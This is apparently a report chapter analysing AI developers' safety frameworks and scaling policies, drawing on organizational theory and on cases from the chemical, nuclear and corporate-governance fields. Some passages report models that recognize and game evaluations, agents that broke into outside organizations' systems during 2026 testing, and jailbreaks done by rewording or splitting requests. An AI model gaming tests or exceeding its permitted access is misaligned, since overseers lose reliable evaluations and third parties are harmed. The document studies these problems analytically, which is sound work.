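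The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic does make three commitments that depend on competitors. The table lists them as they appear in the July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Situation | Commitment | Will Anthropic delay a model? |
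|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

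The first two commitments apply only to models Anthropic calls "highly capable." These are, roughly, models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that would help double the pace of AI progress.

None of the three requires a delay in a close race where even one competitor is careless or won't reveal enough about its safety measures. Suppose Anthropic has four such competitors, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of providing strong evidence that it is careful. The chance that all four do so is only 41 percent. In an April 2026 revision, Anthropic made it clearer that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not commit it to pausing.

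Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a capability threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to announce it.

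One of the people responsible for the change defended it in a separate post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The author pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the author accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if other developers did not.

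Mowshowitz was not persuaded. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said the main change was that Anthropic had dropped its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else had done so first. He asked, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" This is the Nixon effect in reverse, since a company that wanted to avoid such commitments could now point to the developer with the strongest reputation for making them.

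Anthropic's argument is strongest if its pause would give the lead to less careful companies. That depends on how far ahead it is and how long the pause would last, and the old policy accounted for neither. A conditional promise can also encourage rivals to be careful, because it assures them that Anthropic will match their care. But one rival can't trigger the second commitment alone, because every competitor with such a model has to qualify.

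It is hard to say that others followed Anthropic, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own competitor clauses about a year earlier. Anthropic may have followed them, or all three may have reached the same answer because they faced the same problem. No developer appears to have cited Anthropic's change as a reason to weaken its own policy. In September 2026, Altman was still willing to match Anthropic's stronger practice on embedded evaluators.

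### Cheap practices and costly ones

Two companies paused some of their work in 2026 without any rule requiring it. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. Later that month, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused further training and testing of its most capable models.

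These pauses had not clearly spread by early October. ETV Bharat reported that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns, but that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied the whole industry didn't need to slow down. A delayed release also differs from a pause in training, since the company can keep improving the model in the meantime. Neither Google nor xAI appears to have announced a pause in training.

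Cost is an obvious explanation. A few specialists can write a framework in months, but a delay could be far more expensive. Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week at its third-quarter rate, so a two-week delay that cut its revenue for those weeks by just 5 percent would cost it about $130 million, as well as part of its lead. Anthropic's third commitment makes the same distinction, since it covers only safeguards that cost Anthropic no more than they cost the competitor, and need not delay a model.

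But the comparison with frameworks is not quite fair. Meta's framework came more than a year after Anthropic's, so a few weeks is too soon to conclude that pauses won't spread. The pauses also followed the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents, and a company that had found no such problem had less reason to pause. A fairer test would be whether Google or xAI paused after a similar incident of its own.

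### How standards slip when nothing goes wrong

Standards can also fall inside a single company that isn't copying anyone. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea that sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had documented erosion on earlier flights in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until people who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

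Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which a practice that breaks a safety norm gradually becomes normal because no disaster follows. Nobody has to decide cynically that the risk is worth taking, and the people involved may sincerely believe they are being careful.

A record without disasters is weaker evidence that a practice is safe than it seems. A practice that causes a disaster in 5 percent of releases has about a 60 percent chance of causing none in ten releases. For AI developers the evidence is weaker still, because each new model may be able to do things that earlier ones couldn't.

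Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this kind of drift: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organizational divisions that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and declining outside oversight. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, operators had grown used to handling small faults informally, and information about them never reached the people who could have acted on it. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI developers that write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed.

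They also argue that when a technology is new, industry practice becomes the baseline because there is no older standard to compare it with. Normalization can then spread through imitation. If one developer gradually shortens its tests and nothing goes wrong, others may copy the shorter version without knowing that the first developer once considered it inadequate.

Barkett and colleagues say they have not shown that this is happening at AI developers. They write that "consistency is not proof", because revised policies and departing safety researchers could equally mean that companies are learning under difficult conditions. They chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them exceptionally well, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. AI developers also employ many people who study these dangers, to a greater extent than NASA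 and Boeing did. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against the theory too, since both companies treated an incident as a warning. But those incidents were conspicuous, and normalization concerns warnings that people stop noticing.

One proposed test uses policy revisions to distinguish learning from eroding standards. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety. If standards are eroding, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses about rivals should become more entrenched. The table lists five revisions and the reasons the companies gave for them.

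| Revision | Change | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Six months instead of three between full assessments | Frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough testing |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | A new threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programs | It needed to clarify which abilities call for stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An option to adjust its requirements | A rival might release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
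| Anthropic, May 2025 | A security standard that no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The main biological threat involves many users, not the theft of a model |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No unconditional pledge to pause | Careful developers would fall behind careless ones |

The March 2025 revision fits learning, and the two that mention rivals fit erosion. The other two are harder to classify because Anthropic gave safety reasons for loosening a rule. Five revisions chosen to illustrate the test can't settle the matter. Researchers who applied the test to every revision would also need to check the companies' explanations against the dates. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it to a model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's explanation concerned the threat, but the timing also fits pressure to release a product.

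## Whether developers do what their policies say

A company can also leave a strict policy unchanged but not follow it. Meyer and Rowan expected this policy-practice decoupling when organizations adopt a policy to gain legitimacy. Announcing the policy earns most of the approval, while carrying it out takes money, time or freedom from the people in charge. The gap between policy and practice should be widest where outsiders can't inspect the work, because they would withdraw their approval if they saw the gap.

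If the prediction holds for AI, developers will reliably publish frameworks, which anyone can look up, but will be less reliable about doing the testing and security work behind them. Some of the best evidence for the prediction comes from American corporations' promises to their shareholders, because the companies had to put both the promises and much of the follow-up on record.

### Pay plans and share buybacks

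From the 1970s, many large American companies adopted long-term incentive plans for their chief executives. These plans pay the executive in shares or cash only if the company meets performance goals over several years. A plan has no effect until the company makes an award under it.

In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, Westphal and Zajac (1994) studied 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. A substantial number adopted a plan and then used it little or not at all, especially if they had a powerful chief executive or had been performing poorly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans to align the executive's interests with the shareholders'. Westphal and Zajac suggested that later adopters may have adopted theirs for legitimacy. Boxenbaum and Jonsson say more firmly that late adopters were less likely to carry out their plans, and they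 see support for this in a study by Hayagreeva Rao, Henrich Greve and Gerald Davis of how financial analysts start and stop covering companies.

Shareholders rewarded the unused plans anyway. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examined 197 plans that companies adopted between 1985 and 1991. Companies never made an award under 102 of them. In the two days around the announcement, share prices rose by 2.13 percent more than expected for the unused plans and 1.85 percent for the others, and the gains were still there a year later. The gain for an unused plan was 2.83 percent if the company said the plan would serve shareholders' interests, and 1.37 percent if it didn't say this.

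The companies that used their plans announced the first awards at the same time as the plans, so a careful reader could have noticed when the awards were missing. Decoupling can therefore happen without secrecy, as long as few people check.

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied share buybacks at 412 companies. A buyback plan authorizes a company to return cash to shareholders by buying a stated number of its own shares, but doesn't say when. On average, companies bought only about 9 percent of the available shares in a year. They bought less if the chief executive had power over the board, for example because most of the directors had joined after him. They also bought less if they shared directors with companies that hadn't completed their own buybacks, or if they had earlier adopted a pay plan and not used it.

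These effects were modest. With other factors held constant, companies whose chief executives were one standard deviation more powerful bought about 0.4 percentage points less per year. A company whose connected firms had bought none of their promised shares bought about 2 points less than one whose connected firms had bought all of theirs. An unfinished buyback isn't always a broken promise, since a company may run short of cash, though Westphal and Zajac controlled for cash flow and debt.

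The result about shared directors suggests that companies can copy one another in neglecting a policy as well as in adopting it. A developer might likewise learn from a new hire that a rival had skipped a promised test and nobody had noticed.

### What makes companies follow through

Boxenbaum and Jonsson review research on when organizations carry out what they adopt. The table compares some of that research with what outsiders know about AI developers.

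| Condition | Evidence from other fields | Situation at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Christopher Marquis and Cuili Qian found companies reluctant to decouple if close ties to the government meant that officials might check | METR has employee-like access at Anthropic; OpenAI restricts more of what its assessors can see |
| Committed insiders | Peer Fiss and Edward Zajac found decoupling least likely where powerful people cared about the practice and could influence the response | Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer; the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no defined decision-maker at xAI |
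| Dependence on people who care | In a survey of 302 senior financial executives, those under strong pressure from suppliers, customers or shareholders were less likely to set aside the company's ethics code in strategic decisions | Recruits may care; there is little public evidence that investors or large customers have demanded particular safety practices |
| Belief that the practice works | Organizations decouple more often when they doubt it | Nobody can yet show how much a capability threshold lowers the risk of catastrophe |

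Strong coercion can make decoupling more likely, particularly if the organization distrusts whoever applies the pressure. A reluctant developer may therefore respond to a law by adopting a framework without doing much of the work it describes, unless someone also checks.

Based on these conditions, one would expect Anthropic to follow its framework more closely than xAI follows its own. Testing that would require access to both companies' internal records. Their public statements are a poor substitute, because Fiss and Zajac also found that organizations that had not made a promised change proclaimed it most fervently.

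### The 2023 promises to the White House

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

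In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every item, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

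The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months earlier. The table shows some of the highest- and lowest-scoring items and one from the middle.

| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting what their models can do | 16 |
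| Belonging to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reporting which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Belonging to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Testing for every kind of risk the commitments name | 2 |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Running a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

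The results for forums look like decoupling. All 16 companies got credit for membership because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But Wang and colleagues found evidence for only seven that a forum they belonged to shared information about risks. Announcing membership is easier than telling rivals about a dangerous flaw in one's own model.

However, a zero meant only that the researchers had not found enough public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, so some may have kept the others without saying so. This matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.) A company may keep quiet about its security to avoid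 helping thieves, and some signatories largely don't develop models.

The scoring method therefore can't test whether companies neglect work that outsiders can't see. A company that kept every promise in secret would still have scored zero. The results for outside reporting of flaws are better evidence, because companies had promised to encourage it with bounties or similar rewards, which work only if outsiders know about them. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 34 percent.

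Some high scores are misleading too. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and got most of their credit automatically. The other half averaged about 84 percent. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter test.

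### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. One would expect this gap from Westphal and Zajac's work on pay plans, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The six highest scorers all signed in July, and a random selection of seven of the fifteen companies would have about a 1 in 700 chance of including all six.

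But two months is too short for a practice to change from a way of solving a problem into a way of looking respectable, a change that took place over two decades with the pay plans. The July signatories also differed from the September group in other ways. They included most of the largest developers, and Wang and colleagues suspected that their existing business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six top scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association. Inflection, the only July signatory outside it, scored 37 percent, below the September group's average. One company isn't enough to show whether membership, size or timing mattered most, but Inflection's score doesn't support timing as the explanation.

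Safety frameworks would make a better test, because developers published them over more than two years. Anthropic and OpenAI, which published first, also received the two highest scores when SaferAI graded the frameworks in 2025, but those scores measure what the companies promised. A study of whether companies kept their promises would have only twelve to compare, and the early adopters would again be among the largest and closest to the frontier. That is too few companies to separate the effect of adoption date from the effects of size and closeness to the frontier.

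### Promises kept, broken and rewritten

In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute also grades frameworks mainly on their contents. Evidence about conduct is more scattered, and the clearest case concerns whether developers published the frameworks they had promised. Ten months after the Seoul deadline, six of the sixteen original signatories still had no framework that METR counted. Decoupling explains this poorly, because anyone could see that the frameworks were missing. A better explanation may be that breaking the promise had few consequences.

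OpenAI gave SecureBio one day less than agreed to test GPT-6 Astra, falling slightly short of a less visible promise. The public knows this only because an outside group kept track of the time. If a company's own staff had lost a day of testing, no one might have reported it.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. At the end of 2024, Anthropic was the only company in the White House study with public evidence of a program against insider threats. The following May, shortly before it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it decided that the standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. The change may have been justified, but a researcher who compared Anthropic's conduct only with the policy in force at the time would miss it.

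Developers also sometimes do more than their policies say. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their riskier work in 2026, although no rule required it. A company that adopted its framework only for show would have had little reason to pause, except perhaps to reassure the public after its agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

More systematic evidence should come from the yearly outside audits that Illinois will require from January 2028.

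### How staff turn a policy into practice

Whether a company carries out a policy often depends on employees who have to persuade their colleagues. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, mostly as engineers, product managers and researchers. The companies mainly sold business software or ran social media. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, before any developer had published a safety framework. The interviewees dealt with problems such as unfairness and toxic content more than catastrophes, but their position in the company resembled that of many safety staff.

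Ethics staff usually began without formal power. The teams that built the products didn't have to consult them, so the ethics staff gave workshops, made friends and looked for a product manager willing to let them try something. One interviewee recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part in a review. If a measurement proved useful on one product, the staff turned it into a tool for others to use, or built it into the software that engineers already used to test changes.

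At the more advanced companies, an optional review eventually became compulsory before release, alongside the existing privacy and security checks, which required support from senior leaders. Product teams then expected the review and had to think about possible harms in advance. Some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question whether a team had cherry-picked its data.

Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because a fix could delay a launch or weaken a product, while measuring rarely interfered with anyone's work. One scientist, whose company had well-defined guidelines and release procedures, was brought in three months before a major launch, told that the findings didn't matter, and told to "do your best". Another interviewee added a fairness measure to the company's testing platform, but found that getting people to act on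 it was a separate problem.

Some of the staff accepted this. They thought their job was to supply accurate information, and that product managers should weigh it against cost and usefulness. Others worried that their teams could suddenly disappear if executives lost interest, and several lost their jobs shortly before or after the interviews.

The most effective arguments were that a change would prepare the company for regulation, improve the product or contain a crisis. Problems that fitted none of these arguments rarely got attention. Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version a company can release.

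The last two arguments apply poorly to catastrophic risks. A model that could help someone make a weapon may work well for ordinary customers, and once a crisis happens it is too late to prevent it. The argument from regulation has become stronger since the interviews, because safety staff can now point out that a developer risks a fine in California if it ignores its own framework.

A framework can also help safety staff by stating in advance which safeguards a test result will require, so that they don't have to win the same argument before every launch. Most of the interviewees lacked that help. A framework provides it only if the people who can stop a launch apply the rule. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can override its Safety Advisory Group.

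### Whether an empty policy can become a real one

Defenders of published frameworks can reply that a promise is worth having even if the company doesn't intend to keep it, because employees and critics may hold the company to it later. Employment law provides evidence for this. Edelman found that the equal opportunity structures some organizations had set up largely for appearances later changed how those organizations operated. Boxenbaum and Jonsson explain that the people hired to run these structures tried to do the job, even where their employers had meant it to be symbolic.

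Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland found a similar change at American law schools. Staff at first thought it acceptable to keep published rankings separate from their real work, but over time they absorbed the rankings' standards and began to police themselves. Outsiders had chosen what the rankings measured, so the change didn't necessarily make the schools better.

The pay plans are evidence to the contrary. In Westphal and Zajac's sample, 102 plans were not used at the start, and none of them came into use later in the period. These unused plans also seem to have reduced the pressure for other reforms. Shareholder groups wanted companies to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair. In any given year, a company that had recently adopted a plan it didn't use had less than half the odds of separating the two jobs that a company with no plan had.

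An empty policy can do harm. Tammy MacLean and Michael Behnam studied a company whose compliance program had no effect on how it sold its products. The program made the company look respectable while unsound sales practices spread, until they became too widespread to hide.

The difference may depend on who has to carry out the policy. An equal opportunity office employs people whose work and reputation depend on it. A pay plan needs only a board to make awards, and a powerful chief executive can discourage the board from making them. A developer with a large safety staff is more like an employer with an equal opportunity office. But staff can press a company from inside only while they work there, and OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers in October 2026.

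Outside critics have limited power too. Anthropic's pledge to pause was public, so critics could say exactly what had changed when the company dropped it, but they could not make the company keep it.

Voluntary frameworks don't seem to have relieved the pressure for regulation the way unused pay plans relieved the pressure on boards. California's legislature cited developers' existing frameworks when it made frameworks compulsory, so even a framework published only for show can now legally bind a developer, at least until the developer revises it.

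## Whether the shared practices reduce risk

A developer can fully implement its safety framework without reducing risk much, which is called means-ends decoupling. For example, its staff might run every promised test on time, but on a model that recognizes the tests and behaves better during them.

Powell developed this idea with Patricia Bromley in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). They argued that researchers had treated decoupling as a gap between policy and practice and so had missed a more common and consequential gap between means and ends. Organizations face growing pressure to do what they say, in areas from environmental protection to employee morale, even where nobody can tell whether doing it helps. Boxenbaum and Jonsson repeat Bromley and Powell's example of a university under pressure to show the quality of its education and research. The university sets up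 a monitoring system and runs it as promised, knowing that the system measures quality poorly.

Bromley and Powell expected that organizations monitoring work whose results are hard to trace would develop more complicated internal structures, keep reforming themselves, and divert resources from their main goals. A safety team that spends its time documenting tests of doubtful value has less time to develop better ones. Developers do revise their frameworks often, but this could reflect learning as easily as perpetual reform.

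The two kinds of decoupling compound each other. If a policy removes 10 percent of the danger when followed, and a company follows it 90 percent of the time, the company removes 9 percent of the danger. Following the policy every time would raise this only to 10 percent.

### Why popularity is weak evidence

The theory of isomorphism predicts that organizations will adopt a practice that seems proper whether or not it works, so the number of adopters is weak evidence of the practice's effect. The theory doesn't predict that copied practices fail.

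Suppose half of all proposed safeguards work. If developers adopted 80 percent of those that work and 20 percent of those that don't, an adopted safeguard would have an 80 percent chance of working. If they adopted 80 percent of both kinds, the chance would be 50 percent, the same as for any proposed safeguard. The theory in its purest form describes the second case. Real developers probably do somewhat better, since their engineers test some safeguards before adopting them. But if they adopted 80 percent of those that work and 60 percent of those that don't, the chance would still be only 57 percent.

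Researchers have studied what adopters gain from looking legitimate much more than they have studied whether the practices achieve their stated purposes.

### What conformity does for the organization

The working paper *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007) pooled 234 correlations from 51 studies. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. The table shows the average correlations, corrected for measurement error.

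| Relationship | Correlations pooled | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure and similarity | 56 | 0.07 |
| Mimetic pressure and similarity | 89 | 0.09 |
| Normative pressure and similarity | 39 | 0.10 |
| Conformity and the organization's performance | 50 | 0.23 |

All four averages are reliably above zero but small. Each of the three pressures accounts for 1 percent or less of the variation in similarity. Conformity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in performance, and the relationship varied so much between studies that in some settings it may be absent or negative.

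Heugens and Lander divided performance into symbolic benefits, such as public endorsement and a better reputation, and substantive ones, such as lower compliance costs and a higher stock market value. In 2007 they concluded that conformity tended to bring symbolic but not substantive benefits, although elsewhere in the paper they called the evidence on substantive benefits mixed. In a revised analysis, *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (2009), they concluded that conformity improved both and described the influence of social structure on organizations as weak.

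The later conclusion deserves more weight because it is the published one. But a result that changes between two versions of a study probably depends a good deal on which studies the researchers include and how they classify them. In 2007 they had to leave out most of the articles they found because these didn't report the correlations they needed. Successful organizations may also be better able to afford the expected offices and policies, in which case performance leads to conformity as well as resulting from it.

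Even the more favorable result provides little evidence about safety, because the substantive benefits go to the organization. A developer with a respected framework might attract more investors and pay less to comply with the law while its models remained as dangerous as before.

*Customization Or Conformity*, a study of quality programs in American hospitals, comes closer to testing whether a practice works. According to a summary of the paper, late adopters gained legitimacy from the standard version of the program, but the hospitals that kept closest to it were less efficient. Contact with other adopters led early hospitals to adapt the program further and late ones to conform more closely.

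This suggests that a practice can lose some of its value as it spreads, if later adopters copy its form without adapting it to their own problems. Among AI developers, a threshold that suits a company selling a chatbot may not suit one that releases its model's weights, since anyone can then remove the safeguards. The comparison is limited, however, because efficiency is not the same as patients' health, and hospitals that adapted the program may have been better managed to begin with.

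### A chemical program and a nuclear one

Two safety programs in American industry are closer to what AI developers are attempting, because in both, companies set up common standards after a disaster frightened the public.

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. From 1989, the main American chemical trade association required its members to follow Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbors. Supporters expected shared norms and pressure from other members to make the program work without penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested this in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that the program had made members improve faster, and some evidence that members were improving more slowly than other chemical companies.

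King and Lenox's explanation was that companies could enjoy the program's reputation without doing the work it required, because nobody outside checked and the association did not punish members who fell behind. If so, Responsible Care is mainly a case of companies neglecting their policies, and we can't learn from it whether the codes would have worked if members had followed them. Whether the program worked also depends on which outcome is measured. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that membership reduced accidents, but in a separate study they found that members' plants released more pollution than comparable plants.

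The nuclear industry's program has a better reputation. In 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which include engineers from other utilities, visit and grade each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the heads of the other utilities, so a chief executive whose plant does badly has to face his peers. The political scientist Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and concluded that it had made the plants substantially safer. His title refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident anywhere would ruin all of them.

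Plants became more reliable. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically, without warning, about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once. But not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Rees thought that INPO's inspections depended on having the regulator behind them. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The owner made serious changes only after the commission shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

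Three differences help explain why INPO seems to have done better than Responsible Care. INPO's inspectors went into the plants, a regulator could act if a utility ignored them, and unplanned shutdowns gave the industry a frequent, measurable warning sign. AI developers are beginning to get the first two through embedded evaluators and state laws. They don't yet have an agreed warning sign that tracks the risk of catastrophe as closely as shutdowns track trouble in a reactor.

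AI developers also have more reason to keep secrets from one another than American utilities did in the 1980s. Most of those utilities were regulated monopolies in their own areas, so an engineer could help a neighboring utility without his employer losing any customers. If a Google engineer inspected OpenAI's training systems and helped improve them, Google might lose customers to OpenAI.

### When enforcing a rule defeats its purpose

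Outside inspection makes companies do what they promised, so it seems to be the remedy in both cases. But Wijen (2014) argues in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that inspection can also make the promise less useful.

His argument concerns fields he calls opaque, where outsiders have trouble seeing what organizations do, what causes what, and how to measure the results. Companies in these fields can easily pretend to comply, so standard setters respond with precise and uniform rules, strong incentives and a list of best practices for everyone to follow. These measures improve compliance. But in an opaque field nobody knows enough to write rules that suit every case, and a company that must follow the rules exactly has little freedom to find a better way.

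Wijen's examples come from labels for sustainable products, many of which ban child labor outright. Such a ban is easy to check and protects children from exploitation. Critics of Fairtrade, one such label, reported that farmers thought enforcing the ban might reduce poor families' incomes and make their children less likely to go to school. Fairtrade also required small farmers to join cooperatives to give them more bargaining power, but the same critics said this strengthened local cocoa bosses who already exploited the farmers.

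Wijen proposed a theory but didn't test it, and a few reported side effects aren't enough to show that either rule did more harm than good. Among the researchers Wijen cites who measured the effects of sustainability standards, some found improvements, some found modest ones, and others found none or a change for the worse.

If he is right, yearly audits of AI developers could have mixed effects. An auditor in Illinois will check whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, which should reduce the gap between policy and practice. Checking whether the framework lowers the risk is much harder, and the auditor may not be equipped to do it. For example, a framework might promise a fixed set of tests for whether a model helps with biological weapons, and the developer's staff might then discover that the newest model recognizes the tests. Running them would still satisfy the audit,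 but replacing them with an unfamiliar method would be more useful, even though it may look like a deviation unless the developer revises its framework first.

Wijen proposes keeping rules but designing them with the whole problem in mind, encouraging companies to adopt the goal as their own, and allowing variations for particular circumstances. For AI, a rule might require a developer to show that it looked hard for dangerous abilities, without specifying every test. But a looser requirement also gives a careless company more room to do very little, which strict rules were meant to prevent.

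### What is known about the frameworks' effect

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with help from more than 100 experts, is the broadest assessment of the evidence. It describes the frameworks as the most detailed kind of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, and their effectiveness as uncertain. Few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply, because most of the frameworks are recent, companies publish little, and no standard outside audit exists. Bengio and colleagues also found it too early to say how the new laws would affect companies' practices or the resulting risks. The report came out in February, before Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, but a few months of access could not have settled whether the frameworks reduce risk.

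Their judgment is not entirely independent of earlier work on the subject, because Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who helped grade the twelve frameworks, led one of the chapters. But anyone who looked for measured effects on catastrophic risk would probably also have ended up uncertain, since the catastrophes haven't happened.

The evidence that frameworks change what companies do is better. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards, as the frameworks call for. The companies might have done the same without a framework, but a written rule makes it harder to treat an unclear test result as a sign that a model is safe.

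Researchers can partly test whether the extra safeguards work by attacking them. Bengio and colleagues report that attempts to get around safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still relatively often. Some users obtain forbidden help by rewording a request or breaking it into harmless-looking steps. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are among the more effective protections, particularly against accidental harm, but they are also vulnerable to some attacks. These results show that safeguards make misuse harder, but not how much they reduce the chance that someone builds a weapon, which also depends on how many people try, how persistent they are and what else they need.

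The tests that trigger the safeguards are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues write that models recognize tests and now more often exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A framework can't protect against an ability that its tests miss, even if the company follows the rest of it faithfully.

Testing itself did damage in 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into the systems of real organizations. Both companies had safety frameworks and were doing the kind of work those frameworks call for. A developer has to test whether its model can carry out a cyberattack to know which safeguards the model needs. A test realistic enough to be informative may also be dangerous if the barriers around it fail.

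These incidents are evidence that the frameworks, as the companies applied them, did not adequately control the risks of testing, but not that the frameworks made things worse overall. Without tests, the companies might have released models with the same abilities to the public and learned of those abilities only when a criminal used them in an attack. Nobody knows how many other incidents the existing precautions prevented.

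### The cost of sameness

Developers that share a safeguard can fail together, even if the safeguard works well. Suppose four developers each have a 10 percent chance that their safeguards fail badly in a given period. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, and the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent. If the four use identical safeguards with the same weakness, they all fail or none does, so both chances are 10 percent.

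| | Unrelated safeguards | Identical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer fails | 34% | 10% |
| All four fail | 0.01% | 10% |
| Average number of failures | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Sharing the same safety practices doesn't change the average number of failures across developers, but it makes those failures more likely to happen together. Whether that is good or bad depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures.

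Some people who worry about human extinction think it is fortunate that developers are similar. If any one company's AI could kill everyone, a second failure would add no harm, so only the chance of at least one failure matters. Their argument concerns the models more than the safeguards. Developers train similar designs on similar data, so their models are more likely to be all safe or all dangerous. Similarity also helps safety researchers, who can study one kind of system and apply what they learn to the rest.

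Computer security specialists have tended to see uniformity as a source of risk. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers vulnerable to a single attack, because nearly all of them shared the same flaws. A trade association that included some of Microsoft's rivals published the paper, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes the software. It rests on the assumption that society can survive the failure of some computers and use the others to repair the damage.

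The table below shows the average harm under three assumptions. With unrelated safeguards, the chance of exactly one failure is 29.2 percent, of two 4.9 percent, of three 0.4 percent and of four 0.01 percent. With identical safeguards, there is a 10 percent chance that all four fail together and otherwise none do, so the average harm is a tenth of the harm from four failures.

| Harm from one, two, three or four failures | Unrelated safeguards | Identical safeguards |
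|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (the first failure does all the damage) | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (each failure adds the same amount) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
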